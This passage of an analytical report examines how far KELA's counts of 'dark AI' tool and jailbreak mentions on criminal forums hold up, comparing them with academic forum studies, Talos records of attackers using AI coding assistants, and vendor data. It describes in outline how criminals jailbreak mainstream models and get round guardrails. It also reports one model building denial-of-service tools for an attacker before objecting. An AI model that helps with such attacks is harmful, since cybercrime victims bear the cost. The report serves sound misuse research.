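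Commercial interest is more likely to affect which numbers a company promotes and how it words them. Analysts with an archive like KELA's can count mentions of any keyword, and the firm has little reason to issue a press release about a keyword whose mentions fell. The figures in the report can be checked, and the worst exaggeration is in the press release, where the headline had to attract attention.

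### Later citations

Outside the trade press, the 200% figure seems to have had little influence. No government or think-tank publication appears to rely on it. The academic paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) lists KELA in its references, but only for the firm's annual review.

The official body most likely to use KELA's figures was ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which publishes a yearly survey of threats. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) names WormGPT and FraudGPT as tools that criminals use to automate social engineering and speed up the development of malicious software. It cites Trend Micro and Microsoft for this, and none of the 34 footnotes in its section on AI leads to KELA. It also warns that more reporting of a threat "does not necessarily reflect an increased tempo" and may instead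 reflect what the audience is interested in, a caution that applies well to KELA's figures.

ENISA appears to have broadened another company's figure, though. In the section on AI, Boutemeur and colleagues cite KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, for the statement that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". They appear to use the same figure in their executive summary, where they write that AI-supported phishing makes up more than 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide". Both versions include the word "reportedly", but the second covers every kind of social engineering, including telephone fraud, and omits the qualification that AI may have played only a small part.

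## What other measurements found

Jack Hughes of Cambridge, Ben Collier of Edinburgh and Daniel Thomas of Strathclyde studied much the same kind of material as KELA, but found that talk of dark AI tools had been declining since early 2024, a year in which KELA's count of mentions more than tripled. They also found that hardly anyone reported getting much use out of the tools.

### The Cambridge study

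Hughes and colleagues took their data from CrimeBB, an archive of posts from underground forums and chat channels that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre maintains. It holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "LLM", "GPT" and "Claude", and kept the threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. This left 97,895 threads. Many of them have little to do with AI, because one post containing a word like "model" or "prompt" was enough to include the whole thread.

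The researchers then used topic modelling, in which software groups similar texts. It produced 122 topics, 11 of which they identified as being about AI. Those topics never had more than 100 threads a month. That is a small number for such a large archive, but it is probably too low. On six forum boards devoted to AI, the software failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic. If it failed as often elsewhere, the true figure would be about 1.8 times as high.

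Two people also read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and an AI model selected the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting an AI write it. The threads the AI chose were longer and more interesting, but on their own they would have made vibe coding look far more common than it was. The random samples corrected this. A firm that finds posts by searching for the names of AI tools runs a similar risk.

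WormGPT appeared in fewer than 25 threads at any time. Discussion of dark AI tools was mostly about getting them for free or how they might one day affect hacking. Some people posted excitedly about a chatbot that was willing to talk about crime, usually in very general terms. Others complained that the tools could not write working code without a lot of expert help. People who said they had made one widely reported tool admitted that it was only ChatGPT without the restrictions. The study does not name the tool, but it ran on GPT-J, as WormGPT did.

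Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these AI tools had helped beginners learn hacking or build anything that worked. Beginners could already get ready-made malicious programs from other criminals, and many used the forums as much to socialize as to get information.

Discussion of dark AI tools fell from the start of 2024, although sellers kept advertising new ones until late that year. Talk of jailbreaking ChatGPT and other mainstream models largely replaced it. From late 2024, forum members also complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-source models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but these models were slower and less capable.

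Forum members adopted AI to fill websites that exist only to collect advertising money, to run social media bots and to keep up conversations in romance scams. People in these businesses had automated much of their work long before ChatGPT. The researchers were more worried about harassment, including services that sold fake nude pictures of real women, than about AI's effect on hacking.

They later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. They saw a large change from January 2026, when forum members began using Claude for coding on a mass scale, as ordinary programmers were doing. Beginners still struggled to get anything useful from it, and people who finished projects often complained that they could not make money from them.

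The study's main weakness is that it covers only forums that anyone can join, not invitation-only groups or private conversations. Some former forum users may also have moved to Telegram, Discord or YouTube. Hughes and colleagues answer that a really useful tool would have reached the forums anyway, as a product or a tutorial. This is a good argument about tools for beginners, whose sellers need to find customers, but it is much weaker for a skilled gang, which has no reason to tell anyone what works.

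An independent study described by Hughes and colleagues lends some support to the findings on dark AI. Benoît Dupont, Chad Whelan and Serge-Olivier Paquette analysed 160 threads that security companies had collected. They also found that criminals mostly wanted to jailbreak or adopt mainstream AI, and that very few had succeeded with custom-made criminal tools.

### Why the results differ

KELA found far fewer mentions of dark AI tools than of jailbreaks in 2023, but more in 2024 (5,214 against 4,167). In the Cambridge data, interest shifted from dark AI tools toward jailbreaks during 2024, though both findings could be right.

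The yearly total of mentions of dark AI tools can rise even if interest falls sharply during the year. If KELA had recorded 800 mentions in January 2024, and the number had then fallen by the same amount each month to 69 in December, the total for the year would have been 5,214. That is the total KELA reported, and it is more than three times the total for 2023. These monthly figures are invented, but KELA's published totals are as consistent with them as with steady growth.

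Hughes and colleagues counted threads, while KELA may have counted every post, so their figures could reflect similar amounts of discussion. If 25 threads a month each contained 17 posts naming WormGPT, they would produce 425 mentions, close to KELA's monthly average of 434.5 for all dark AI tools.

KELA's search method may also have favoured dark AI tools over jailbreaks. To be counted, a mention of a jailbreak probably had to include both the word "jailbreak" and a chatbot's name, while a mention of a dark AI tool only had to include the tool's name. The search would therefore have counted the question "does WormGPT still work?" but missed "does this still work?" posted under a jailbreak.

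The two categories are also hard to separate. By KELA's definition, a jailbroken ChatGPT with a new name belongs in both. News stories collected in OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) describe two WormGPT products that ran on xAI's Grok and on Mixtral. The Cambridge topic model put WormGPT and jailbreaks in one topic. The finding that one category replaced the other therefore seems to rest on the researchers' reading of the threads, which is good evidence but harder for others to check.

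Telegram could account for part of the disagreement. KELA collects posts from it, and Trend Micro found several channels there exploiting the WormGPT name. If sellers moved from forums to Telegram during 2024, the tools would have appeared less often in the Cambridge data while KELA's total kept rising. But KELA also describes Telegram and Discord as growing hubs for jailbreaks. A general move to chat channels should have raised KELA's counts for both jailbreaks and dark AI tools, so it doesn't explain why the count for dark AI tools rose faster.

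Repeated advertisements might explain the increase in mentions that KELA found. A seller gains by repeating a product's name, while someone who shares a jailbreak for free has less reason to do so. If KELA counts copies, one seller who posted the same advertisement in ten channels every day of 2024 would have produced 3,660 mentions, which is more than the whole increase.

The most plausible explanation combines several of these. Interest probably peaked in early 2024, and sellers kept advertising, increasingly on Telegram, after most forum members were no longer interested.

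### Fourteen posts a day or 122,000

Dread is one of the largest English-language discussion forums on the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software. In *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues examined nine Dread communities devoted to fraud and hacking. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions.

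AI terms appeared in 0.40% of the posts and 0.27% of the comments. These averages include almost five years before ChatGPT existed, so they somewhat understate how common the terms became later. Mentions were about 20 times as frequent after its release, but still came to only 29 a month. The names of five criminal models, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, produced 109 matches in eight years, compared with 968 for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT.

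A single hacking community accounted for 62% of the talk about AI, while the communities for attacking banks and laundering money mentioned it eight times between them. Sundriyal and colleagues found no evidence that criminal models had substantially changed how people carried out fraud. They caution that their data come from one forum, and that criminals may not describe their methods in semi-public discussions.

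CrowdStrike, another security company, got a similar ranking from a different set of forums, with no dark AI tools in the top five. ChatGPT was by far the most discussed AI tool, followed by Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Claude, according to The Qldr's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online*.

Other companies' totals differ greatly from KELA's. The threat-intelligence firm Flashpoint counted over 22 million illicit posts that discussed or advertised AI for crime in the first half of 2026. For *Threat Zone 2026* (2026), the Russian security company BI.ZONE examined more than 7,400 posts about AI models and tools.

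| Source | Material counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Matches for five criminal models in nine Dread communities | February 2018 to January 2026 | 109 |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Posts and comments with any AI term in the same communities | February 2018 to January 2026 | 1,102 |
| KELA | Mentions of dark AI tools | 2024 | 5,214 |
| BI.ZONE | Posts about AI models and tools that its analysts examined | Published in 2026 | Over 7,400 |
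| Hughes and colleagues | Forum threads containing an AI-related search word | November 2022 to December 2025 | 97,895 |
| Flashpoint | Illicit posts discussing or advertising AI for crime | January to June 2026 | Over 22 million |

Flashpoint's figure is about 122,000 posts a day, roughly 8,500 times KELA's 14 mentions a day of dark AI tools in 2024. Flashpoint counted a much broader category, probably from a much larger collection, so the gap does not reflect an equal rise in criminals' interest in AI over two years. A company can make the criminal AI market look tiny or enormous by choosing what to count. Even a perfect count of posts would miss some criminal use of AI, because criminals now run models on their own machines and depend less on public forums, according to Flashpoint.

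### Evidence of actual use

There is much better evidence that criminals use mainstream AI than that they use the branded tools in KELA's count. At the end of 2025, Trend Micro looked for criminal models built from scratch and found none of note. Xanthorox, a $300-a-month service, claimed to run its own uncensored model on its own machines, but Trend Micro's analysis strongly suggested that it was passing customers' requests to mainstream models from companies such as Google. KawaiiGPT, a free alternative to WormGPT, relied on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi.

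ThreatDown (2026) traced the infrastructure behind some of the most active malicious AI tools and likewise found that they ran on AI rented from well-known providers. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) concludes that most attackers prefer jailbroken mainstream models to models they run themselves.

This is in some tension with the move to open-source models that KELA reported in 2026, though a minority can be growing while most people still prefer something else. ThreatDown found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, that their publishers had labelled as free of guardrails. Such models are therefore easy to obtain, though many people download them for lawful reasons.

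The most direct evidence comes from Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco. AI coding programs keep a record of what users ask and what the AI does in reply, and Talos collected these records from attackers' computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes people using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini to write malicious software, run larger criminal campaigns and look for software flaws.

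Results depended heavily on skill. Novices built malicious tools that technically worked but did little, and could not improve them. Advanced users built what Biasini calls "astonishing capabilities". Some people in the third group were looking for flaws to report for a reward, which can be legal, so not all of the records are evidence of crime.

Talos and the Cambridge researchers disagree about guardrails. Biasini reports that they gave little protection and that most attackers got what they wanted without sophisticated methods. In one case, a model built tools for a person who ran denial-of-service attacks before it produced any objection to helping. Hughes and colleagues, who describe their paper as critical, were surprised to find guardrails useful. They argue that even a guardrail people can get around slows criminals down, which makes it harder for beginners to use AI on a large scale.

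Talos and the Cambridge researchers looked at different people. Talos studied people who were already using AI tools and had carelessly left records where researchers could find them. Its evidence shows that guardrails often fail, but not how many people give up. The Cambridge evidence shows plenty of frustration, but may miss people who got past the guardrails, because they had no need to complain on a forum.

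Companies that investigate attacks also report more advanced use than the Cambridge researchers saw on forums. Check Point says AI now does hands-on work during live break-ins, including a criminal breach of several Mexican government agencies. It also describes a developer who used AI to produce VoidLink, an 88,000-line attack program, in under a week. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) adds that criminals adopted AI widely but unevenly, and that existing expertise was the deciding factor, which agrees with both Talos and Cambridge.

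Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. This number is small, but it counts only people who had actually used the model, and it leaves out misuse that Anthropic didn't notice. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI often leaves no visible trace in an attack, so attackers probably use it more than security companies can prove. It also found that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks, with limited evidence of new kinds.

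Victims' reports point in the same direction. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures showing over 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million. These figures are rough because victims can't always tell whether a fraudster used AI.

KELA was right to warn that AI would matter to crime and to include jailbroken public models in that warning, but it had much less reason to lead with tools such as WormGPT. Its claim that AI lets inexperienced people carry out attacks is only partly supported. Talos saw novices make working tools, but skilled people gained far more.

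### KELA's forecast for 2025

In the 2025 report, KELA predicted that both of its counts would be "much higher" the next year. By early 2026 it had the data to check this, but neither count appears in the main findings it has published since.

KELA's *The State of Cybercrime 2026* (2026) has a section that reviews three of the firm's predictions for 2025, about AI agents, state-backed groups posing as hacktivists, and stolen passwords, and marks all three "confirmed". The section does not include the forecast about mentions.

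The evidence for the first confirmation is weak. KELA writes that breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to others on the network, has "collapsed to 27 seconds", and calls this "the new baseline". The number comes from CrowdStrike, and according to The Qldr it was the fastest case of the year. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes, which is worrying but still about 64 times as long as KELA's baseline.

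KELA's press release for the same report, *Cybercrime Hits Record Scale with 2.86 Billion Credentials Stolen in 2025* (2026), counts 7,549 ransomware victims, an increase of 45%, and reports that infostealer infections on Apple computers rose from fewer than 1,000 to more than 70,000. It calls malicious AI "cybercrime's weapon of choice" but gives no figure for mentions of dark AI tools or jailbreaks.

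The leading figure in KELA's 2026 AI report is the 49,700 active session cookies for AI platforms that KELA saw on dark-web markets, rather than a count of mentions. A session cookie is a small file that keeps a person logged in to a website, and a thief who copies it can often use the account without a password. This measure is more concrete than mentions, since each cookie could open a real person's account. But it measures theft from people who use AI, and would rise as more people signed up for chatbots even if criminals had no interest in using AI themselves.

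KELA may have dropped the old counts because it thought the new measures were more useful, but another tripling of mentions would have made an obvious headline. The Cambridge findings make it unlikely that talk of dark AI tools on open forums rose much in 2025, though KELA's own total could have risen because of Telegram advertising or because KELA collected more data. The forecast for jailbreaks is more plausible, because forum members were still looking for new ones in 2026 as the old ones stopped working.
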